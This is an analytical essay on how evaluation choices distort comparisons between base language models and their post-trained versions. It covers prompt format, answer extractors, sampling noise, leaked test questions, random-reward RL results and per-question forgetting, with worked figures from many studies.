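Chan and colleagues also tested 13 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 7,600 prompts such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," where "Sam made dinner" is a valid conclusion. In 7,600 matching prompts, the second sentence was "Sam made dinner" instead, which doesn't establish whether Ann had lunch. Most of the models completed most prompts of both kinds by repeating the clause that had appeared only once, which looks like logic on the first kind and a fallacy on the second.

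The experiment shows that a model can reach a correct conclusion by copying a pattern. The team tested no post-trained models, so it doesn't show that they do any better. It also doesn't show how often base models give wrong answers as teaching material on ordinary tests. This can't be usual on well-designed tests, or base models would score lower than they do. When a prompt contains five correctly solved questions, a correct answer to the sixth is the likely continuation. Chan and colleagues accept that worked examples could in theory control for the problem, but they object that the examples bring confusions of their own, since a model may pick up only the format of the answers or how often each label occurs.

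Another way around the problem is to test models without asking a question. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, collected 88,910 multiple-choice questions and used a language model to rewrite each option as a plain statement. They tested 95 models in two ways. First, they gave each model the question and its options and asked for only the answer. Second, they gave it each statement separately and counted the one that was most predictable to the model, per token, as its choice.

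Instruction tuning let much smaller models reach a given score on prompted answers, but it barely changed how models ranked statements. Bondielli and colleagues concluded that it mainly improves how a model turns its preferences into an answer. This fits the idea that prompted tests understate the knowledge of many base models. But ranking statements is a weak measure of reasoning. It gives the model no chance to work through a problem, it depends on the wording, and the most predictable statement usually beat the runner-up by very little. A model could become much better at solving problems in steps without its rankings changing.

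### Gemma 3 at 47.8% and at 67.5%

Published scores for Google's Gemma 3 models show how much the choice between letters and free text can change a result. MMLU-Pro tests models on questions from 14 fields, most with ten options each. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) reports 49.4% for the 27-billion-parameter base model and 47.8% for its post-trained version, a small loss. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports 67.5% for the same post-trained model.

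| MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | Base, options scored | Post-trained, options scored | Base, Google's figure | Post-trained, Google's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9 | 29.8 | 29.2 | 43.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4 | 39.8 | 45.3 | 60.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4 | 47.8 | 52.2 | 67.5 |

The first two columns come from Hu and colleagues, who used the settings of Hugging Face's leaderboard. Hugging Face lists these as five worked examples and plain accuracy over ten choices. Software scores each option by the probability the model assigns to it, so the model writes nothing. This suited Hu and colleagues, who also needed the probabilities to measure confidence.

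Google tested its post-trained models zero-shot, and most likely let them write out their reasoning before answering. The two sets of base scores differ by three points at most, while the post-trained scores differ by 14 to 21, so the discrepancy is specific to the models that would normally write out their reasoning. Prompt wording could hardly explain it. According to the test developers' summary on LLM Stats' *MMLU-Pro Leaderboard*, scores varied by only about 2% across 24 styles of prompt, and writing out the reasoning raised scores on MMLU-Pro but not on the older MMLU. The smallest post-trained Gemma model, the 1B version, scored 14.2% in one test and 14.7% in the other, both close to random guessing. This small difference also fits the explanation that written reasoning caused the discrepancy, because a model that weak has little to gain from it.

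Both results can therefore be right. When the model has to name an option immediately, post-training lowers the 27B model's score by 1.6 points. In normal use, the assistant's score is closer to 67.5%. But the 15-point difference between Google's base and post-trained scores can be credited to post-training only if Google tested both models in the same way. The base model can also work through problems in steps, as its 82.6% on GSM8K suggests, and might score higher on MMLU-Pro if it could do so there. Finding out how much of the 15 points is due to post-training would require running the base model with written reasoning and suitable examples.

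The option-scoring result also seems to conflict with Bondielli and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning helps a lot when a model has to answer directly. The five worked examples may explain the difference, because they already show a base model how to answer, which leaves much less for instruction tuning to add.

### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Many people read it as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. Both versions were assistants, but these readers made the same mistakes people make when comparing an assistant with a base model.

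The most striking result was the drop in GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers, from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. The researchers asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told the model to think step by step. They also gave it programming problems, and the share of replies that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied within days in their newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*. All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model could get full marks by always answering yes. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried composite numbers, they found that the March version tended to call numbers prime whether or not they were, and the June version tended to call them composite. Because the test included only primes, this change in the default guess looked like a collapse in ability. The programming result came from the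 June version putting its code between rows of backticks, which make code display neatly in a chat window. Python can't run the backticks, so working programs counted as failures.

But some of the decline remained when Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added 500 composite numbers to balance the set. Accuracy fell from 84% for the March version of GPT-4 to 51% for the June version. Giving the same answer every time would score 50%, so the June version barely beat that, while the March version must have distinguished many of the primes from the composites. The researchers attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to follow the instruction to work step by step. The drop mattered for anyone relying on that prompt, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 could no longer do the arithmetic.

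### Gains that shrink when the base model gets a fair test

Poor testing can also make post-training look better than it is. In a 2025 essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Some had reported gains from surprising sources, such as random rewards, a single training example or the model's own confidence. The essay compared each paper's score for the model before training with either Qwen's official score or one measured by Hochlehnert and colleagues, a group that included Prabhu. Most of the papers had reported starting scores that were much too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did under better testing.

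One of the seven was *Spurious Rewards*, which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, most of them deliberately bad. It reported gains on Math-500 of 28.8 points with correct rewards and 21.4 with random ones, from a starting score of about 49%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the model's starting score at 64.3%, which would reduce the two gains to about 14 and 6 points.

That subtraction isn't quite fair, because the better test might also have raised the trained model's score. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers without rerunning the models, so their essay shows that the gains are unreliable but not how large they really are.

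*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, from the same team as *Spurious Rewards*, gives more evidence of how much the prompt matters. Without any training, putting meaningless lorem ipsum text around each question raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on Math-500 by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as training on random rewards had. Adding "Let's solve this using Python." raised it by 15.0%. If meaningless text can raise a score almost as much as training does, the training may have added very little reasoning ability.

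The models that Hochlehnert and colleagues retested themselves allow a properly paired estimate. They used sampling settings and a template that suited each model, and averaged ten runs on the AIME competitions and three on Math-500. The table shows the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, three models that other groups trained from it by reinforcement learning, and Qwen's own instruction-tuned version.

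| Average accuracy (%) | Math-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 64.3 | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9 | 22.7 | 10.7 |
| LIMR | 76.5 | 30.7 | 7.8 |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4 | 28.0 | 8.8 |
| Qwen's instruction-tuned version | 82.9 | 15.7 | 10.7 |

Reinforcement learning still added 12 to 15 points on Math-500, about the same as the corrected calculation for *Spurious Rewards* gives for correct rewards. The gain on this test is therefore real, but roughly half the size first reported. On AIME 2025, none of the three models clearly beat the base model. Hochlehnert and colleagues took the contrast with AIME 2024 as a sign of overfitting to older tests.

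Even their careful setup may have been unfair to some base models. The ordinary Qwen2.5-1.5B base model scored 3.3% on Math-500, while its instruction-tuned version scored 57.5%. In Lyu's tests, this base model's replies ran on to the token limit. If that happened here too, much of the 54-point gap may come from base-model answers that the software could not read.

### Answers that move into the box

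Most of the papers in Chandak and colleagues' essay were about mathematics. Developers also report that reinforcement learning on mathematics raises scores in other subjects, which they take as evidence that reasoning ability transfers. Lyu tested how much of such a gain could come from the answer extractor alone.

The method needs no further training. Lyu generated replies from base models and their RL-trained versions, then scored the same replies twice. One score came from extractors copied from public code, and the other from a new extractor that accepts a clearly stated answer either in a box or in the text. If g is the gain according to the public extractor and g′ the gain according to the new one, then

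$$\text{format share}=\frac{g-g'}{g}$$

On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B gained 30.6 points with an extractor that reads only boxed answers, but 9.8 points with the new extractor on the same replies. The other 20.8 points, or 68% of the 30.6-point gain, came from answer format.

Lyu's main result pools four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models from the SimpleRL project on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the new one, so the format share is 82%. The base models boxed 26.6% of their readable answers, and the RL-trained models boxed 58.3%. On Math-500 and GSM8K, where both boxed nearly every answer, there was almost no format gain with extractors that read only the box. The result therefore casts little doubt on mathematics gains like those in the table above.

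Lyu checked the new extractor in several ways. Language models read a sample of the replies and put the format share at 77%. They were not shown the correct answers or which model had written each reply. The share was still 79% when the prompt asked for a box. But in a trial with a different prompt, it was only 31% for one pair of models on MMLU, because the base model often failed to state a readable answer and the RL-trained model did state one. It is debatable whether that counts as a gain in format or in ability.

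The choice of extractor mattered even more. On the ARC-Challenge replies, Qwen's own extractor, which also picks up letters in ordinary text, gave a gain of just 1.0 point. Another gave a loss of 1.8 points because it searched for a line beginning "Answer:" that the prompt had not requested. The median gap between the highest and lowest gains from the same replies was 15 points across all of Lyu's combinations of model pair, test and prompt.

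The 82% doesn't apply to the gains SimpleRL's developers published. They used a script based on Qwen's extractor, which is much less prone to this error, and Lyu did not repeat their test. In the one larger pair with a measurable gain, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with a different recipe, the format share was only 2.1%, with a 95% interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. That base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked. Extractor error can therefore account for most of the gain in one pair and almost none in another, and telling these cases apart requires rescoring the replies.

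### One answer on a 30-question test

Even with a good prompt and a reliable extractor, sampling makes scores vary from run to run. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each on AIME 2024, changing only the random seed for sampling tokens, and scores varied by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computers changed its score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds.

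Their retests of models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B show what this does to a comparison. Over ten runs, the starting model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. DeepScaleR, an RL-trained version, averaged 37.0%, with a standard deviation of 6.6. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations and each model runs k times, the standard error of the difference between the averages is

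$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{k}}$$

With ten runs each, the standard error of the difference is 2.6 points, so DeepScaleR's lead of 8.3 points is more than three standard errors and is unlikely to be luck. With one run each, the standard error would be 8.2 points, and the better model would score lower about one time in six. Open-RS2, another RL-trained version whose developers had reported strong gains, led the starting model by only 2.6 points, which is less than one standard error even after ten runs.

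Repeated runs remove only the randomness of sampling. It takes a larger test to show whether a model would keep its lead on a different set of 30 questions. If two models each answer about half the questions correctly and their errors are independent, a test needs about 5,000 questions for a two-point difference to reach two standard errors. MMLU-Pro has more than 10,000, so Gemma 3 27B's loss of 1.6 points when it has to name an option immediately is probably more than noise. On AIME, which has 30 questions, a loss of that size would be about half a question.

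## How test questions in the training data distort the comparison

Even with a fair prompt, a good answer extractor and a large test, a comparison can be distorted if one of the models was trained on the test questions. Many test sets are on the web with their answers, so they can easily end up in pretraining data. In a paired comparison, training on the questions can make post-training look worse or better than it is, depending largely on when that training happened.

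### Copies, near-copies and practice

A leaked question is one that appears in the training data word for word, usually with its answer. A near-copy has the same content in different words. For example, a test question about how fast Anna ran when she covered 100 metres in 20 seconds might appear in the training data with Tom as the runner. Both are forms of contamination. A model can also train on different questions that involve the same kind of task, such as thousands of science questions with four lettered options. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) introduced the term "training on the test task" for this practice and treats it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

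It can be hard to tell whether training on near-copies of test questions makes a model familiar with the test or teaches it the underlying skill. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), researchers trained models on near-copies of questions from MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy on MuSR rose by up to 22 points while scores on a control test stayed flat, which looks like familiarity with one test. But when the researchers did the same with MBPP, a set of short Python problems, scores also rose on HumanEval, a separate set of Python problems, which looks more like learning to program.

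### Which way the error goes

Suppose a fraction f of the test has leaked, and the leaked questions are of average difficulty. If a model's true accuracy is a, and it answers the leaked questions with accuracy m, then

$$\text{measured score}=(1-f)\,a+f\,m$$

Suppose post-training lowers a model's true accuracy from 50% to 45%, but a fifth of the test questions were in the post-training data, and the post-trained model answers all of those correctly. Its measured score is 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 100% = 56%. The base model never saw those questions and scores 50%, so the comparison shows a 6-point gain instead of the true 5-point loss.

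Now suppose that post-training raises true accuracy from 45% to 50%, but the same fifth of the test leaked into pretraining. The base model scores 56%. If the post-trained model no longer reproduces any of the leaked answers, it scores 50%, and post-training appears to lower accuracy by 6 points. If it reproduces them all, it scores 60%, and the gain shrinks from 5 points to 4. When both models reproduce every leaked answer, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by the share of the test that didn't leak, so a test that has leaked almost completely can't reveal much of a gain or loss.

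Test questions leaked into pretraining data can also inflate the assistant's score instead of the base model's. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pretraining of four small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 base models on 25 billion tokens. They trained two versions of each model, one on clean data and one with five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test questions mixed into the first 2 billion tokens. The contaminated models' scores jumped at first, but by the end of the 25 billion tokens the two versions scored about the same.

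The researchers then gave both versions the same post-training, which contained no test questions. The contaminated versions moved ahead again, by about 2 to 4 points in nearly every case. Someone comparing a contaminated base model with its assistant would credit those points to post-training. Each gap is weak evidence by itself, because the margin of error on GSM8K is nearly 4 points for scores around 50%. The evidence is mainly that the pattern recurs across models and tests. After SFT, the advantage appeared only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, a smaller advantage also appeared on two tests that had not leaked, which suggests those models had learned something useful from the leak.

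### Base models that can recite the test

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, checked whether test problems had leaked into training data by giving models the beginning of a problem and letting them continue. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the original problem, which asks for how many n 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different problem, about divisors.

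| Problems completed word for word from the first 60% (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two tests are newer than the Qwen2.5 models, and the ability disappears on both. Shown only 60% of each Math-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Llama. These results are very hard to explain unless Qwen's training data included Math-500 problems. But they don't show how much the leak raised Qwen's score, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it also remembers.

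Some newer base models can recite most of a test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. The paper counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full with its reference answer, and none of it had been in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96.3% of HumanEval and 80.1% of GSM8K, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 9.1% and 0.8%.

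The researchers then rescored the models with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last of the four, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. This penalty is too harsh to estimate ability. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the questions could still earn credit, so the model got about 86% of those right. If none of those questions had leaked, the leak added about 5 points to the original score. It may have added more, because the strict matching rule probably missed some questions the model had seen.

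Evidence of leaks in post-training is weaker. The same researchers tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, whose tasks come with hidden grading rules. While solving 63 tasks, it stated what appeared to be hidden rules in nine of them, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so in one. When asked to list its instructions for a task on harmonising a melody in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro included the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Harmony textbooks also give standard vocal ranges, so it could have known these from general knowledge. The researchers attribute the leak to post-training, but comparing two finished models can't show at which stage the rules entered the training data.

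### The same practice for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested how much practice matters by giving all models the same amount. They began with 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and fitted their scores on MMLU and GSM8K to the equation

$$A=\alpha\,\max(0,\log C-c)+\theta N+r$$

where A is accuracy, C is the computation spent on pretraining, c is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

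They then fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and θ fell to roughly zero on both tests. From late 2023, some developers had put instruction data into pretraining, and others had picked their pretraining data by its effect on test scores.

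A further experiment suggests that practice with the question format mattered more than leaked answers. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, the newer models had no advantage when the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the full answers. When the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options, the newer models had a large advantage. On MMLU they made the opposite change, removing the letters, and the advantage disappeared. Memorised answers would probably have helped in both formats.

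The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because models trained on 600,000 mathematics problems learn mathematics as well as a test format. The models scored similarly after all this shared training, but they may not have been equally able before it.

The same problem affects comparisons between a base model and its assistant, because post-training is practice at answering questions. If a developer included much of that practice in pretraining, post-training has less to add. A small gain may reflect a well-prepared base model rather than poor post-training. The MATH gains of 9 to 40 points in the Olmo 3 report's comparison therefore can't be used to rank the developers' post-training methods.

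### Why random rewards helped Qwen

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models by GRPO with rewards that carried little or no information about which answers were right. One reward was decided by a coin toss for each answer, another went only to answers that matched a particular wrong answer, and a third went to any answer in a box. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's reported score on Math-500 rose by 21.4 points with coin tosses, 24.1 with wrong answers and 13.8 with boxes. OLMo 2 models improved clearly only when correct answers were rewarded, and Llama models' scores mostly stayed flat or fell with the uninformative rewards.

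Part of Qwen's gain reflects the low starting score that Chandak and colleagues criticised. There are several explanations for the rest.

Wu and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards on Math-500 mainly to leaked test questions, which the training helps the model recall. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards gave no reliable gain. This supports their explanation, but the new problems also differ from Math-500 in other ways. They are long calculations with answers such as 6490.42220471333, and the team had to replace the usual right-or-wrong reward with one for getting close to the correct answer.

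Shao and colleagues have a different explanation, in which the training favours the useful habit of writing code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to Math-500, although it had no way to run it. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Training with the uninformative rewards raised the share with code to around 90% or more. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also did better with code, but most of the other models did not. When the team made eight models begin their answers with a sentence about using Python, scores rose for the two Qwen2.5-Math models and for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Scores fell for the other five, including by 21.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 19.4 points for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B.

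It is less clear how rewards assigned by coin toss could strengthen any habit, since they should push each answer up as often as down. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops pushing a token up once its probability has grown by a set proportion, such as 20%, in one round of updates. At 20%, the limit for a token with a probability of 0.10 is 0.12, but the limit for one at 0.85 is 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability. Likely tokens therefore tend to become more likely. When the researchers switched clipping off, the improvement did not reliably appear.

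In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated that this bias is too weak to teach a model anything useful. They also found that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models, which suggests that test questions leaked into Qwen's training data don't fully explain the gains. They argue that accurate models benefit because they produce few wrong answers that could be rewarded at random. But in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), rewarding incorrect answers improved Qwen3-8B and not Llama 3.1 8B or OLMo 2 7B. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies used different rewards and Chen and colleagues included models already trained on a stronger model's answers.

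An experiment on OLMo 2 7B separates the effect of the model from the effect of the answers it is trained on. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared a checkpoint from the end of ordinary pretraining with one from 5 billion tokens into midtraining. They trained both on the same answers with the same coin-toss rewards, 16 times each, and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems. With answers written by the later checkpoint, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. With answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6.

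Luck also played a large part. In the runs where the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average, its best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, which accounts for about 4.2 of the 4.5 points. But leaked test questions can't explain gains on newly generated problems. Those gains more likely came from skills that the model had learned in midtraining but did not yet use reliably. Leaks may still explain much of Qwen's gain on Math-500, where there is direct evidence of them.

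The same training can therefore help one family and harm another, because the result depends on what each model learned in pretraining. A researcher who tested a flawed reward only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B might conclude that it was harmless, and then see scores fall on Llama.

### New questions, altered questions and searches

The simplest remedy is to test both models on questions written after their training data were collected, including the assistant's post-training data, which may be more recent than anything in its base model. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models Shao and colleagues trained, training with rewards other than the correct ones changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. On AIME 2024, random rewards had added 10.2 points. The smaller changes on the newer test fit the explanation that the 2024 questions leaked into the training data, but 10 points on AIME is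 only three questions, and the 2025 questions are also harder for Qwen.

Using new tests doesn't remove the effect of practice. Hugging Face chose GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MuSR for its second leaderboard partly because current models were unlikely to have seen them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still found that newer models had an advantage on both tests, which disappeared once older and newer models had equal practice. Later models can also learn the questions themselves. Two years later, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could write out 34.6% of the main GPQA set with its answers.

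Researchers can also alter existing questions. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The models may have memorised solutions to the original tasks, or the altered tasks may be harder. The Math-Perturb scores in the M42 study are ambiguous in the same way.

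Testing both models on both versions helps, because extra difficulty should lower both scores. The quantity to look at is how much more the assistant loses than the base model:

$$D=\big[S(\text{post},\text{original})-S(\text{post},\text{altered})\big]-\big[S(\text{base},\text{original})-S(\text{base},\text{altered})\big]$$

A positive D doesn't prove memorisation. If an assistant falls from 80% to 60% and its base model from 60% to 45%, D is 5 points, but each model has lost a quarter of its correct answers. Kocyigit and Yildirim used a clean version of the same model as the control, which is better but requires training the model twice. A steady score also doesn't prove that the questions are new to a model. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in common test problems, including problems from tests it can partly recite.

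When the training data are public, researchers can search them for the test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 post-training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, close copies and similar meaning. The check for similar meaning is important because paraphrased test items get past filters that only match strings, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes. The soft-contamination researchers found near-copies in Olmo 3's training data despite its developers' strong efforts to filter them out. A search also has to cover every stage of training, because post-training on clean data can bring out the effects of test questions that leaked into the pretraining data.

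Once a search has found the overlap, researchers can score both models on only the questions without a match. This avoids marking down a model for questions it could have solved anyway, though the remaining questions may be easier or harder than those removed. When the training data is private, researchers can still give both models equal practice before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a way to do this without a separate training set. Each model trains on one example from the test and then on the remaining test questions, which are also used for the final scoring. In a base–assistant pair, however, the extra practice could also repair damage from post-training, so researchers still need the scores from before it.

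## Counting the questions a model loses and gains

The comparisons so far mostly subtract one average score from another, but an average can stay the same while the model gets different questions right. Suppose a base model gets 60 of 100 questions right. After post-training, it gets ten of those 60 wrong and ten of the other 40 right, so it still scores 60%. If the ten it now gets wrong are about drug doses and the ten it now gets right are about algebra, a doctor using the model would be worse off.

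Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted these changes one question at a time. They call the share of questions that go from right to wrong "forgetting" (F). The share that go from wrong to right is "backward transfer" (BT), a term from research on models that learn one task after another. If aᵢ is 1 when the model answers question i correctly and 0 when it doesn't, then over N questions

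$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=1,\;a_i^{\text{post}}=0\},\qquad BT=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=0,\;a_i^{\text{post}}=1\}$$

Average accuracy changes by BT − F, so two large numbers can cancel.

### Allowing for lucky guesses

Most of the tests are multiple-choice, and a model that guessed right before training may guess wrong afterwards without having forgotten anything. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among the k options. Each lucky guess then comes with k − 1 unlucky ones on average, so a model with accuracy ā gets (1 − ā)/(k − 1) of the questions right by luck. Multiplying this by the error rate after training gives the forgetting expected from chance, which they subtract:

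$$F_{\text{true}}=\max\!\left(F-\frac{1-\bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a^{\text{post}}),\;0\right)$$

The chance term for backward transfer works out to the same number, so the correction usually leaves the net change alone.

If a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on four-option questions and it gains no questions, raw forgetting is 10 points. Subtracting the chance term, (0.20/3) × 0.30 or 2 points, leaves 8. Harmon and colleagues use the same fall in accuracy as their example but put the corrected figure at about 6%. This figure appears in both their first version, from October 2025, and the published paper, but it doesn't follow from their formula.

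They also report a ceiling on forgetting, which is the share of questions the model knew, rather than guessed, before training. It equals (kā − 1)/(k − 1), or zero if that is negative, and is 73% in the example. Eight points of forgetting is a much larger share of what a model knew if its ceiling is 20% than if it is 73%.

### What the models lost and gained

The study covers almost 30 combinations of model and training. The main text describes 12 public benchmarks with nearly 100 subdomains, though the appendix lists 18 datasets. In most cases, models could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, at a temperature of 0.6. The team ran every dataset with at least three random seeds. They call forgetting low below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above 20%.

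The table compares nine post-trained models with their base models, after the correction for guessing. The R1-Distill models learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers, and QwQ is a reasoning model from Qwen's developers.

| % of questions | Forgetting, all subjects | Backward transfer, all subjects | Forgetting, culture | Forgetting, knowledge | Backward transfer, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
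| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 8.5 | 10.5 | 11.7 | 6.8 | 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8.2 | 11.0 | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 8.0 | 8.9 | 14.0 | 23.4 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 6.7 | 8.2 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 10.8 | 11.4 | 25.3 | 20.6 | 19.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 9.3 | 15.4 | 29.0 | 11.7 | 35.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 8.7 | 14.3 | 19.3 | 20.1 | 34.3 |
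| QwQ-32B | 5.4 | 10.3 | 15.7 | 13.2 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B Instruct | 21.4 | 6.7 | 27.0 | 25.4 | 15.1 |

Qwen2.5 14B is close to the hypothetical case in which the average doesn't change. The shares of questions it loses and gains differ by less than a point, but together they make up about a sixth of the questions.

Apart from the last row, forgetting is low or barely moderate overall, and every model gained more than it lost. Reasoning training produced larger gains than ordinary instruction tuning. Starting from the same Llama base model, R1-Distill gained 28.9% of the logic questions and Instruct gained 17.0%, and R1-Distill also forgot slightly less overall. Larger models forgot a little less. In a separate series of Qwen2.5 models specialised for code, forgetting after instruction tuning fell from 13.0% at 3B to 8.4% at 32B.

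The worst losses are in culture and knowledge, but the tests cover less than those labels suggest. "Culture" consists of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on judging whether sentences about sport are plausible and one on recommending films. "Knowledge" includes a task on counting objects and a reading test. Because the culture tasks are so narrow, a 25% loss on them is weak evidence that Llama lost a quarter of its knowledge of human culture.

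### The exception

Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct lost the ability to answer 21.4% of the questions and gained it for only 6.7%. On the two culture tasks, the share it answered correctly, excluding lucky guesses, fell from 46.3% to 9.0%. Harmon and colleagues read its answers and found that the main cause was that it followed the prompt poorly. Sometimes it wrote random text in several languages.

R1-Distill-Qwen 7B forgot 8.7%, less than Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, although the starting scores for both come from the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The base model's specialisation in mathematics therefore can't explain the larger loss by itself, and the difference must come from the later training or the test. In the test, Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct had a limit of 4,096 tokens, an eighth of the limit for R1-Distill-Qwen 7B. Its loss also stood out less when a language model extracted the answers instead of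 pattern-matching software. A model that ignores instructions is a worse assistant, but its scores on history or film questions are then weak evidence of what it remembers.

### How much would an unchanged model forget?

At a temperature of 0.6, a model can answer the same question differently on two runs. The correction for guessing should remove these flips, but it removes too few.

A model that knows 73.3% of a set of four-option questions and guesses at the rest scores 80% on average. If it is tested twice with no training in between, it guesses 6.7% of the questions correctly the first time and misses three quarters of those the second time, which makes 5 points of raw forgetting. The formula multiplies the 6.7% by the overall error rate of 20%, so it subtracts only 1.3 points and leaves 3.7% forgetting in a model that hasn't changed. The subtraction is too small because the formula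 applies the overall error rate to guessed questions, which the model is more likely to miss. Averaging over more seeds doesn't help, because every pair of runs has the same expected error.

The error is probably smaller in practice, because models don't guess uniformly and often prefer the same wrong option each time. Intellect-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, provides a rough check. Harmon and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning left it largely unchanged, and they measured 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer. An unchanged model with the same accuracy would show about 3% of each if it guessed at random each time on four-option questions.

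The team also tried a stricter count, using only questions on which two runs of each model agreed. It correlated strongly with the corrected measure and showed the same overall trends. That is good evidence about which models and subjects lose more, but it doesn't establish exactly how much they lose. Forgetting of 15% or 20% is well above what guessing should produce. I put much less weight on a figure of 4% or 5%, or on the small advantage of larger models.

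Larger models answer more questions correctly and guess less often, so fewer of their answers flip at random. This could explain about half of the fall from 8.5% to 6.7% between Qwen2.5 3B and 32B.

Comparing two runs of the same base model would measure the error directly. The team has released its logs of each answer, so other researchers could do this without rerunning the models.

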